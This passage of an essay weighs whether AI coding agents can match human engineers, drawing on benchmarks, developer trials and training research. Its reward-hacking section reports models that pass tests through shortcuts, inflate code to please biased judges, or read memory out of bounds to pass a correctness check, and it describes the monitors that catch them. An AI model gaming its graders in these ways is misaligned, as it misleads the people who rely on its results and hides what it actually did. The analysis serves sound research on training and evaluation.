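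The experiment with prompts provides contrary evidence. With instructions to avoid clutter, GPT-5.5 wrote code that was far less eroded, but it fully passed only 18 steps instead of 29, and each step cost 11% more. If clean structure helped agents much within eight steps, the tidier programs should have become cheaper to extend and more often correct. The instructions may have interfered with the model's work on the task, which would hide a benefit. Clean structure may also take more than eight steps to break even, or erosion and verbosity may not measure the parts of structure that agents need.

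*BUILD-AND-FIND* (Lin, 2026) studied how agents read code, separately from how they change it. Agents built small databases and web frameworks from a hidden specification, and other agents then answered questions about the design choices in the code. They answered almost every question correctly, but this means little because agents that saw only the multiple-choice questions also got 97% right. Agents with access to the code had to read more of some repositories than of others to find the answers, so structure seems to affect how much work an agent has to do to understand a program. Lin did not test whether the repositories that took less reading were easier to change.

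A company could also let the structure decay and have an agent clean it up later. *SWE-Prometheus* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents could improve real repositories without a list of what was wrong. The score is the share of the possible improvement that an agent achieved, averaged over six areas such as tests, documentation, structure and security. The average scores of ten models on 22 repositories ranged from 0.06 to 0.58. Depending on the model, up to 23% of runs broke something that had worked before.

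Some of that improvement may be superficial. Wu and colleagues also applied a standard template that added the same kinds of files to every project, regardless of the code. It scored 0.27 on a batch of ten repositories. In one project, the template's only test checked that true is true. An agent that cleans up this way makes the repository look better maintained without making the next change easier.

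Faster work alone does not make design less important. If an agent does everything twenty times as fast as the engineer, designs A and B still take the same total time at three changes, because building and changing them speed up equally. But the agent loses less time if it chooses the wrong design. After ten changes, choosing A has set the engineer back seven working days and the agent less than three hours. For many companies that would be a good reason to start with the simple design and rebuild it if the program turns out to matter. MirrorCode suggests that agents are good at this kind of rebuilding, since the old program shows what the new one has to do.

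Rebuilding a program can replace only what is inside it. Once the accountants have built templates around the export's columns, an agent can rewrite all the code that produces the export overnight, but it can't move a column without breaking the templates. As code becomes easier to replace, the choices that other people depend on will account for more of the value of good design. SlopCodeBench and MirrorCode both set those choices in advance.

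## Direct comparisons with human engineers

Few of the results so far include a human score. Most direct comparisons cover one narrow kind of work or compare people who use AI with people who don't.

### What a fair comparison needs

To find out whether an agent would build the spreadsheet export better than its own engineer, the invoice company should give both the same request, information and time, and the same chance to question the customer and revise their work after a review. The chance to revise matters because METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of human changes, even after an earlier review. The graders should not know who wrote which version. The engineer should already know the code, since the company would be unlikely to give the job to someone who didn't.

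Two of these conditions conflict. An engineer who has spent three years on the application remembers which customers complained about the last export, and the agent can learn this only if somebody wrote it down. She should keep that advantage if the company is deciding who should do the job, but both should work on a program that is new to them if it wants to know whose judgement is better.

"The same time" can also mean different things. If an engineer needs eight hours at $100 an hour, and an agent needs twenty minutes and $5 per attempt, the agent can make 24 attempts one after another in the same eight hours, or 160 attempts for the same $800. The extra attempts help most when a computer can pick the best one, for example by timing every version of a program.

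### Programming contests

Contests meet several of these conditions. At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three students had five hours to solve 12 problems. OpenAI's system solved all 12, and the best human team solved 11. According to OpenAI's account, reported by The Decoder, the system received the same PDF as the students, had the same five hours, and sent its programs to an official judge. The judge was automatic, so the grading was effectively blind.

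Both sides could also try again after a rejection. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad as saying that the system solved 11 problems on its first try and the hardest on its ninth. The effort is harder to compare, because OpenAI had both GPT-5 and an experimental model generating solutions, and five hours of that may be far more work than three students can do.

The result also depends on which people the AI is compared with. The University of Illinois team had won the North American championship, yet it solved 8 of the 12 problems in the final and came 20th out of 139, according to ACM@UIUC's *UIUC ICPC Triumphs* (2025). Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10, fewer than the best team. But Google DeepMind (2025) notes that the best AI and human solutions together would have solved all 12, so Gemini solved a problem that the best team had not.

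A programming contest isolates the step from a complete problem statement to a correct and fast program. It tests some edge cases, because the judge runs each program on inputs the contestants have not seen, but contestants can work out the extremes from the description of the input in the problem statement. They don't have to discover what a customer meant. Readable code earns no extra credit, and the program has no further use once the judge has accepted it.

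### Anthropic's hiring test

Anthropic's test for performance engineers, who make programs run faster, is closer to a real job. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes how Hume built the test and why he had to replace it. Candidates had four hours, later two, to reduce the number of clock cycles a slow program took on a simulated chip. They could use AI. More than 1,000 people completed the test, and Hume found that it predicted who would do well at the company.

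By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored better by letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet do the whole test. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost every candidate's four-hour result. Hume made the test harder, and the new version remained useful for several months, until he tried Claude Opus 4.5 on it.

Opus 4.5 passed in under an hour, then stopped because it had concluded that the chip's memory allowed no further improvement. Most people reach the same conclusion. After Hume told it what cycle count was possible, it found the trick that gets around the limit, and by the end of two hours it had matched the best score a human had achieved in that time. The hint makes this session a poor comparison with human engineers, but Opus 4.5 beat the human scores in a more controlled run.

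| Attempt | Clock cycles (fewer is better) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, many hours | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 in an ordinary session, about equal to the best person in two hours | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, two hours in Anthropic's own test system | 1,579 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours in that system | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, many hours in an improved system | 1,363 |

The person who set the two-hour record had relied heavily on Claude 4, so the comparison was between Opus 4.5 and a very good engineer using an older model. The short time limit favoured the model, since people typically spend half of it reading and understanding the problem. With no time limit, the fastest human solution was still substantially better than any result in the table. Giving Opus 4.5 nearly six times as long in the same system improved its result by only about 6%. Anthropic has released several stronger models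 since, and they may have closed that gap.

Hume's first attempt at a replacement shows what such a test leaves out. He based it on a difficult problem from his own work, rearranging data on a chip without slowing down its memory. Opus 4.5 avoided the problem by rearranging the whole computation, which Hume had not thought of. This would not have worked in his real program, but the test allowed it. Similarly, an agent could build a faster export by sending every invoice to the user's browser and hiding the forbidden ones there, and only someone who knew the permission rule would object.

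The test measures speed on a machine with fixed rules, so it provides little evidence about specifications and none about maintenance. Hume says Anthropic's performance engineers still have plenty to do, including hard debugging, system design, working out how to verify that systems are correct, and making Claude's code simpler and more elegant. He adds that these skills are difficult to test objectively without a lot of time or shared context.

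### Developers with and without AI

In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to make them faster, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

This trial is one of the few in which the developers knew the code well. But it had only 16 developers, as Fortune reports, and some had little practice with the tools. Domenic, a participant who worked on Google's Chrome browser, could not use most of the leading coding tools in his day job and had tried AI-assisted coding only in weekend side projects.

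METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, and 4% less for the 47 new ones. Both results are consistent with no effect, since the intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) analysed the same data and put the overall speed-up at 6%, with estimates from 5% to 25% depending on the tasks and developers.

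METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty.

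A few missing tasks of that kind can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes twenty hours by hand or two with AI. All ten take 38 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a saving of 47%. If he submits only the first nine, both totals are 18 hours and the trial finds no effect.

Asking people directly does not solve the problem. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. They put the figure for March 2025 at 1.3 times, although developers in METR's first trial were slower with AI around that time. The survey respondents were not the trial participants, and they estimated value rather than speed, but METR suspects their estimates are too high. Its staff, who knew about the earlier results, gave the lowest estimates.

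Even a perfect trial of this kind would compare people who have a tool with people who don't, rather than comparing the tool with a person. Suppose an agent writes the export in ten minutes and the engineer spends four hours checking it, when she could have written it herself in three. The trial would record a slowdown of more than a third, even if the agent's version was better than hers would have been. Conversely, an agent with poor judgement can make a good engineer faster if she makes all the decisions and it only does the typing.

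A third group, in which the agent works alone, would separate these cases. The researchers would also have to grade the results, because time doesn't measure quality. Some developers in METR's second trial said the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed depending on whether they used AI.

### Can other people extend the code?

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested the maintainability of AI-assisted code in two stages. In the first, developers added a feature to a recipe-finding web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, 75 new participants each extended a randomly assigned solution from the first stage without using AI. If AI had made the code harder to maintain, participants who received AI-assisted solutions should have needed more time or produced worse code than those who received the others.

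They did not differ significantly in either respect. Borg and colleagues wanted at least 128 people in the second stage but had only 75. That gave them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation, which is large for such studies, but only about a 17% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. They would therefore probably have missed a small loss of maintainability, which adds up over hundreds of later changes.

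The trial also took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common. Most participants who used AI relied on assistants such as GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, and nobody left the whole task to an agent. Developers chose what to keep, so the trial shows that AI help did not noticeably worsen their code. Several participants found the tasks too simple, and bad structure is unlikely to cause problems in a simple task.

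Evidence from larger projects is less reassuring. He and other colleagues had earlier studied 806 GitHub projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor. According to Borg and colleagues, the projects produced code much faster, but the code became more complex and drew more warnings from static analysers. Neither complexity nor warnings measure whether the next engineer needed longer to work on the code. The two-stage design measures this, and researchers could repeat it with agents writing the original code and both people and agents extending it.

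### Output at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. The average active developer proposed 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

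Only part of that increase is due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output with that developer's output before using AI, and with the same month's output from coworkers whose AI use had not changed. By this method, AI multiplied output by 1.46. Other methods gave smaller effects, and He and colleagues trust the direction of the result more than its size. The gain was about 12% when a developer first used AI and grew over many months. It was much smaller in old repositories than in new ones. Both findings may help explain why METR's first trial, with developers new to the tools working on mature projects, found no gain.

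The developers do not seem to have reached the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Quality did not drop suddenly either. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change stayed roughly flat. After submitting an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same repository within two weeks than to submit a new feature.

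These are weak measures of quality. Someone has to notice a fault before anyone can undo it, and a sales assistant who finds the whole firm's invoices in her export may not report it. If output doubles and the rate stays flat, there are also more faults in total. Bug fixes grew faster than other work, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes were to old code or new code.

The study comes closest to a direct comparison when it measures AI-written pull requests against others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written requests were about as likely to be merged and needed no more rounds of review, but they took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge. The company decided which changes to label as AI-written, and developers may have given AI the safer work. Reviewers could presumably see the label, so their reviews were not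 blind.

Reviewing also changed during the study. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human other than the author fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automatic AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. By the end, people commented on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%. The standard for merging may have become easier to meet, which would make a stable merge rate less informative.

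### From code to released software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table gives the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

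| What they counted | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The effect is smaller for measures that are closer to something a customer can use. Similarly, developers published more new apps on app stores, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise.

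Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows, which means that more of one hardly makes up for a lack of the other. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights gives a feel for this number. Let *C* be the amount of code and *H* the human work on it, both relative to their levels before AI. Then

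output = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *C*, the amount of code, rises to 2.8 while *H*, the human part of the work, stays at 1, output rises to only 1.24. Even unlimited code would raise it to only 1.26. If *H* doubled while *C* was 2.8, output would reach about 2.3.

The equation assumes that human work is the limit, but the data also fit other explanations. Agents may write many lines where a person would write few, or customers may not want more releases. The study also leaves out companies' internal software and measures quality only through ratings and downloads.

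Even if people are the bottleneck, they are not necessarily better than AI at the remaining work. They may be doing it because companies do not yet trust AI with it, or because nobody has tried giving it to agents. The company that He and colleagues studied moved much of its reviewing to AI within months.

### Whose judgement is in the code?

AI companies often report how much of their code AI writes. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) cites two such figures. In October 2024 Google said that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. In September 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the share at his company at "70, 80, 90 percent". At the company studied by He and colleagues, the share of pull requests labelled as AI-written reached about 90% in 2026.

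These figures do not show who made the decisions. Suppose one engineer talks to the customer, writes the specification, decides that the server should build the file in the background, and rejects two drafts before accepting the third. Another engineer pastes in the customer's sentence and merges whatever the agent returns. If the agent typed every line in both cases, AI wrote 100% of the code each time, but in the second case it also chose the design and decided who may see which invoices.

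The figures also depend on what the company counts. If it counts lines, wordy code from an agent raises AI's share even when the division of work stays the same. Suppose an engineer and an agent each do half of a job, and either half would take the engineer 300 lines. If the agent uses 700 lines for its half, AI has written 70% of the code.

*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* cites a 2025 study in which experienced developers reported using agents as assistants and making the design and main implementation decisions themselves. This suggests that humans kept control, at least when experienced developers used earlier agents. Code review records are more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces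 of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a small number of very active people may account for it.

*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests people made with AI were closed without explicit review. Those from contributors who did not own the code went through faster, and with less scrutiny, than changes from core members. One would expect the opposite if maintainers were using their own judgement to make up for these contributors' lack of it.

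A recorded approval does not show how carefully the reviewer read the code either. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about half of all pull requests received a human approval without a comment. The reviewer may have read every line and found nothing wrong, or may have barely looked at the change. A company could test its reviewers by planting known faults in some proposed changes, much as researchers break programs to test a specification, and counting how many the reviewers catch before the merge.

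## Whether engineering judgement can be trained

Today's results are a poor guide to how good later agents will be at engineering judgement, because that depends on whether AI companies can train judgement as successfully as they have trained models to pass tests.

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *How to fully automate software engineering*, expect that AI can be trained in engineering judgement. Companies would first train models on the work of human professionals, then have the models practise in simulated jobs where the results are graded. The three work at Mechanize, which builds such simulated jobs for AI labs, so they have a commercial interest in the argument. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, hope that agents can eventually exceed people by setting their own exercises. Jason Wei argues more generally,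 in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, that the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it.

By contrast, the MIT-led paper *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (Gu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) listed nine difficulties that AI still had with software engineering.

Spelled out, the argument that AI will surpass human engineers needs five premises:

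1. Good engineering consists of decisions whose results somebody can observe.
2. AI companies can turn those results into a training signal.
3. The signal stays accurate while the model learns to satisfy it.
4. Training on the signal can take a model beyond the people whose work it learned from.
5. No part of the work needs a human by its nature.

### Can anybody see whether a decision was good?

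Many engineering decisions have visible results, such as whether the export leaks invoices or whether the accountant's program can read the dates. Jason Wei gives the example of Instagram, which took a team of engineers years to build, although any layperson can quickly check that the website works.

But a layperson can't check whether the website will be easy to change next year, and some good decisions have no visible effect. If an engineer keeps the permission rule in a single function, nobody sees the leak that a second copy would have caused. The company also never sees how the design it rejected would have turned out. Erdil and colleagues themselves list maintainability and the avoidance of "trapdoor decisions" as hard to grade.

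An AI company can run the comparison that the invoice company can't afford, by having agents build both designs, make the same ten later changes to each, and add up the cost. This would still miss some results, such as the effect on accountants who have built templates around the columns. But human engineers also learned design by watching what happened to earlier designs, and each has seen only a few. If the results were impossible to observe even in principle, they couldn't have learned the skill either. The first premise therefore seems sound for most of the work, though observing some results is slow and expensive.

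### Learning from tests

In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks, and training makes the behaviour that earned a good grade more likely. For coding, the grade usually comes from tests. The model gets a repository with a bug, works on it as a coding agent would, and submits a change. A program then runs the tests and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fail.

In GRPO, a widely used training method, the model attempts each task several times, and each attempt's score is compared with the group's average. Suppose a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and one attempt in four passes. The average is 0.25, so the passing attempt is 0.75 above it and the others are 0.25 below. Training makes the steps of the passing attempt more likely and those of the others less likely. If all four attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them.

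When tasks are hard, a model's attempts often all get the same result, which gives it nothing to learn from. In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 63 groups of four attempts at fixing planted bugs. All four attempts failed in 47 groups and all four passed in three, so 79% of the groups gave the model nothing to learn from. A stronger model solved 17 of the 47 failed tasks at least once. After brief training on the stronger model's solutions, the weaker model passed some attempts and failed others on three of five retested tasks, so it could start learning from practice on those. Erdil and colleagues want to begin with human examples for the same reason.

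The gains from training can be large, but they aren't guaranteed. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a 72-billion-parameter open model rose from 11% to 39.0% on SWE-bench Verified. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a failed attempt to train a model on about 280 SWE-bench tasks with the same kind of all-or-nothing reward.

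A shortage of tasks used to be a serious limit. In early 2025, according to Gu and colleagues, researchers' collections offered only a few thousand tasks, all in Python. In February 2026, *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues) credited reinforcement learning with much of the recent progress but still described a scarcity of large collections with reliable tests. By September, *SWE-MILE* (2026) cited one collection in 20 programming languages and another with around a million tasks. But more tasks don't guarantee faster progress. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* mocks the hope that each new round of training will finally have the good environments that previous rounds lacked.

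Tests also leave out much of what maintainers care about. Liang and colleagues' method gives every step of an attempt the same credit. If a model copies the permission rule into the export and the tests pass, training makes the copying more likely too. Gu and colleagues warned of this effect in 2025, because correct but poor code often receives a high reward.

### Grading work that tests cannot grade

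A rubric can reward some of the qualities that tests miss. In *CODESKILL* (2026), the rubric reward is the fraction of yes/no questions that the work satisfies, so a change that satisfies four of five questions earns 0.8. If three of the five concern readability and one concerns permissions, readability counts three times as much as permissions, even if nobody intended it to.

*SWE-TRACE* (2026) instead has an agent write a weighted rubric for each issue, which may name the functions that should change or a property that the change must preserve. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) instructs rubric writers to avoid criteria such as "best practice" unless they define what evidence counts. A criterion such as "the export calls the existing permission function" would be easier to grade consistently than "good structure". But someone still has to know that this function matters, and the maintainers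 who wrote FrontierCode's rubrics had that kind of knowledge about their own projects.

A simulated client could provide the reward for training an agent to question customers. Suppose the client has five requirements, and the agent earns the share it meets, minus 0.02 for each question. An agent that asks nothing and meets two requirements earns 0.40. One that asks four good questions and meets four requirements earns 0.72, so training would favour asking. Gu and colleagues point out that such a reward has to cover later benefits, because a question does not itself bring the code closer to completion. In one of their examples, an agent was asked to limit a table to 25 rows but was not told whether users should be able to change the limit. It fixed the limit at 25 and failed the tests, but succeeded when it also received the project's discussion of the issue. A model trained with simulated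 clients may learn to handle them and their fixed lists of requirements instead of real clients.

Feedback from real users can also help train a model. For *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team collected 125,528 work sessions in which the company's senior engineers used a coding assistant. A language model labelled each reply from the engineers as approval, rejection or neither. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Misunderstood requests accounted for 21.1% of the negative replies, so the feedback covers requirements as well as code. Training on it raised the score on one private benchmark by 13.3 percentage points. But users can react only to what they notice. If an engineer accepts the export without spotting the leak, training on that response reinforces the mistake.

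Training could reward good design by measuring how much work later changes take. If the reward is higher when building a program and changing it ten times takes less work in total, the model learns to spend longer on the first version to make it easier to change. But if every training exercise includes ten later changes, the model will also do this for a customer who only ever wants one spreadsheet. The exercises would need realistic sequences of requests, perhaps from the histories of real projects.

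Proofs offer the most exact reward, since a checker either accepts a proof or doesn't, but they can reward only what the specification covers.

### Planting bugs and repairing them

Self-play could supply exercises without human-written issues or tests. In Wei and colleagues' method, one model plays two roles. As the planter, it explores a working repository and finds out how to run the tests. It then breaks the program, for example by removing code or undoing an old change, and weakens the tests so they no longer catch the bug. Automatic checks confirm that the original tests fail on the broken program. As the repairer, the model is shown what the planter removed from the tests and has to make the full set pass again. It receives a reward of +1 for success and −1 for failure.

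The planter's reward depends on *s*, the share of repair attempts that succeed:

reward = 1 − 1.8*s* if some attempts succeed and others fail

reward = −0.8 if all attempts succeed or all fail

reward = −1 if the bug fails the automatic checks

The planter's reward is 0.55 for a bug that the repairer fixes in a quarter of its attempts, and −0.35 for one that it fixes in three quarters. The planter therefore does best with bugs that are hard but not impossible to fix.

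Wei and colleagues started from an open model with 32 billion parameters. Self-play raised its score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-bench Pro. Throughout training, it scored higher than a copy trained on human-written issues and tests. When simply told to plant a bug, the model tended to make trivial changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, which taught the repairer little. The elaborate reward for difficulty worked barely better than a reward for any valid bug.

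Liang and colleagues saw a much smaller gain from their own version of this method. Their model improved from 27.7% to 29.1% on SWE-bench Pro, about as much as its score varied between repeated evaluations. They used a different model and only 101 starting issues, so the two results don't contradict each other. Adding a stronger model as a teacher, and choosing tasks on which the teacher did better, raised the score to 31.7%.

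Even the better result is about repairing code. A planted bug has a known solution, the original code, so fixing it means restoring part of somebody else's design rather than choosing one. Wei and colleagues also left out written bug reports, partly because a computer can't easily judge the quality of free text. Their agents still improved on issues written in ordinary English, without practising on them. But this kind of self-play gives a model no practice in finding out what the invoice company's customer needs.

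### What happens when a model learns its grader

Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. During training, each successful cheat makes the next one more likely, so reward hacking affects more than a benchmark score.

The Qwen Team measured this with one of its smaller models, Qwen-Turbo. It trained one version on test results alone. For the other, a monitor recorded each attempt's commands, opened files and network access, and reduced the reward for shortcuts such as opening the original pull request. The table gives averages over three SWE-bench variants, and its last row is the sum of the two above it.

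| | Tests alone | Tests and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that triggered the monitor | 37.8% | 1.3% |
| Passed the tests with a shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests without one | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| All attempts that passed | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A company that looked only at test results would have preferred the first model, although it solved far fewer tasks honestly. Late in training, the share of tasks it solved honestly fell sharply, while its overall pass rate could stay high.

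The improvement may be smaller than it appears in the table, because the monitor used in training also classified solutions as honest or not. Any shortcut it missed was counted as a real solution. To reduce this problem, the Qwen Team had an AI reviewer periodically inspect new attempts and add any new shortcuts to the monitor's list.

A grader can also mislead a model that does nothing so plainly dishonest. Suppose a judge compares two designs for the export and gives one point to the design it picks. A perfect judge always gives the better design 1 and the worse one 0. A judge that is right 60% of the time gives them 0.6 and 0.4 on average, so the gap between their average scores is 0.2, a fifth of the gap with a perfect judge.

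If the mistakes are random, more comparisons will fix this. The majority verdict is right about 85% of the time with 25 independent comparisons, and about 98% with 101. The Qwen Team's AI judges of web pages show a similar effect. They ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, even though they agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. Ties may explain part of the disagreement.

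Now suppose the judge is still right 60% of the time overall but favours longer code. It is right 80% of the time when the better design is longer, but only 40% of the time when the better design is shorter. In the second case, a majority of 101 comparisons will pick the worse design about 98% of the time, and adding more comparisons makes this error more likely.

If the better design is also the longer one in half of the comparisons, this judge picks the longer design in 70% of all comparisons. Being longer therefore gives a design an average advantage of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, twice the 0.2 advantage of being better. Adding lines is also much easier than improving a design, so the model will probably learn to add lines.

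The Qwen Team saw this happen when judges looked only at the code and screenshots of web pages. The models wrote more and more code to raise their scores. Code length stayed stable and the pages improved when the judge received recordings of the page in use, with buttons clicked and forms filled in. When the team used this judge to select the best of four attempts as training material, the score on a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84.

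Training is therefore still worth pursuing despite reward hacking, but graders need constant repair. The Qwen Team concludes that "no fixed reward function" keeps working as models improve, and that graders have to improve with them. Someone has to notice each new trick before the grader can be fixed. Gu and colleagues describe AI-written code for multiplying matrices that seemed remarkably fast until people found that it passed the correctness check by reading memory outside its permitted range. An unnecessary layer of abstraction is harder to spot than a downloaded fix or an improper memory read, because the design looks much like a careful one and the judge may share the model's bias towards it.

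For tests, the third premise holds as long as people or other models keep watching for tricks. It is much less secure for design rubrics. A reward based on how much work later changes take would be harder to game, though a model could still exploit it by preparing only for the kinds of change in the exercises.

### Games and designs

AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, given only the rules, and became better than any human. Because it didn't learn from human games, its skill wasn't limited by the quality of human play. Wei and colleagues follow this example for software.

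Jason Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to train. Go meets them much better than software design does.

| Condition | A game of Go | Tests for the export | The export's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| People agree on what is good | The rules decide | Mostly, once somebody has written the tests | Engineers often disagree |
| Checking is fast | Immediate at the end of the game | Seconds or minutes | Months or years |
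| Many solutions can be checked at once | Yes | Yes | Only in simulation |
| The result closely follows quality | Yes, over many games | With some errors | Staff, customers and luck also matter |
| Solutions can be ranked by degree | By games won | By attempts passed | Roughly, by the cost of later changes |

The delay and the other influences make real outcomes a very weak teacher. Suppose one design saves 10% of the working time on average, but similar projects differ from each other by 50% (one standard deviation) for unrelated reasons. The number of projects with each design that would give an 80% chance of detecting the saving is

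2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 / 0.1)² ≈ 390

Few companies complete that many comparable projects, and those that do would have to wait years for the answer. A simulation can finish in an afternoon, and it removes most of this noise because the same agent can make the same ten changes to both designs. But the answer then depends on whether those changes resemble what customers will ask for, a prediction that Go doesn't require.

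Where results are exact and quick, AI has already outperformed most or all of the people it learned from, as in the programming contest where OpenAI's system beat every team. But such a lead may not last. In 2023, AlphaDev used reinforcement learning to find record-breaking code for sorting lists of three to five items. According to Gu and colleagues, a person soon wrote a shorter and faster version by hand. A later search algorithm improved on both versions and took about a hundredth of the time AlphaDev had needed.

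The training experiments provide weaker evidence. Wei and colleagues showed that self-play beat training on human-written tasks, but that result compares two training methods and doesn't show how a model compares with engineers. Liang and colleagues' student model scored 31.7% on SWE-bench Pro after training, still well below its teacher's 38.5%. *Scaling Environments and Verifiers for Software Engineering Agents*, a Berkeley thesis, reports that detailed automatic feedback helped models translate a large C library into Rust, a safer language. On the hardest coding tasks, though, even strong feedback was not enough, and reward hacking was a recurring failure.

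A model might still become better at design than the people whose examples it learns from. People can often recognise a better design than they would have thought of, so their judgements can be used to reward designs better than their own. An engineer also sees perhaps a few dozen programs age over a career, while a model could learn from the histories of many thousands. Both advantages depend on a signal that separates good designs from merely elaborate ones. The fourth premise is therefore well supported for problems with exact, quick results, but remains an open question for design.

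### Ability, authority and accountability

People who say that software will always need human engineers may mean that people will always do the work better. They may also mean that a person has to approve the work, or answer for it when it goes wrong, regardless of who does it better.

A contract can require a human to approve an agent's changes, but that isn't evidence of which has the better judgement. Suppose the invoice company has a bank as a customer, and their contract requires a named engineer to approve every change to the permission rule. She has to sign even if the agent is better than she is at finding leaks. If the bank drops the clause next year, the agent can release changes without her, though it is no better at the job than before.

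Accountability may improve judgement, but training can also penalise carelessness directly. An engineer who might lose her job over a leak has a reason to check twice, and nobody can dismiss an agent in a way that matters to it. The company can still pay for damage that its agents cause, as it already does for its employees. An agent that leaks less data than the engineer does is safer for the customer, whatever its motives.

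The customer's wishes are private, which is an obstacle for human engineers and agents alike. Deciding what she wants and which risks she accepts is up to her and isn't engineering work. The fifth premise therefore looks right about ability, but it doesn't follow that companies will or should remove people from the process.

Human approval is useful only if the person can judge what they are approving. According to MIT Sloan, Catalini and other researchers warn that people with this skill are becoming scarcer, because they learn it through the entry-level work that AI is taking over. If so, the bank's clause might stay in force long after the signature has stopped protecting anyone.

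Erdil and colleagues expect that once AI writes the code, many engineers will move into managing products and teams until AI can do that too. They think software engineering may be among the first white-collar jobs that AI begins to automate and among the last that it finishes automating.

### The MIT-led case and what has changed

Gu and colleagues write that high levels of automation should be possible, with people deciding what to build and how to balance difficult trade-offs. Press reports made their paper sound like a verdict against AI, and the German technology site heise headlined its report *Humans do it better*. The paper's claims about what models could not do were about the models of March 2025.

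At that time, most AI coding systems did not use engineers' tools, and the paper treated choosing a tool and interpreting its output as a major difficulty. Coding agents now do both routinely. The shortage of training tasks outside Python has eased. Gu and colleagues also described problems that require very complex reasoning as extremely hard for models. Since then, OpenAI's system has solved every problem in the contest final, and Claude Opus 5.5 has proved more than a thousand small programs correct. Very large programs are still difficult, but less so now that an agent has rebuilt a 16,000-line toolkit.

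The paper's points about judgement have held up better. In one example, a user asked for astropy, a Python library for astronomers, to support a new file format, and the models wrote code that could read the format but not write it. Developers know from common practice that a program that reads a format should usually write it too. FrontierCode 2.0 added more requirements of this kind, and the best model in its October results scored 45.5%.

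Gu and colleagues also wrote that an engineer has to know how a system might develop, and that models were unable to plan at that level. Gu told Brodsky in *AI can write code, but can it beat software engineers?* that designing a programming language, for example, requires thinking about all the ways people will use it. Agents can now build a compiler for a language that people designed, but when they extend their own programs step by step, even the best agents pass every test in only about one step in six.

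The two sides disagree more about how far along the work is than about the remedy. Gu and colleagues recommended more realistic training environments, records of how developers really work, examples of vague requests, and rewards for asking questions that prove useful later. Mechanize sells such environments, and its founders' essay, published two months after the paper, lists almost the same missing pieces: open-ended requests, maintainable code and decisions that are hard to undo.

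## Forecasts of when AI will match or pass the best engineers

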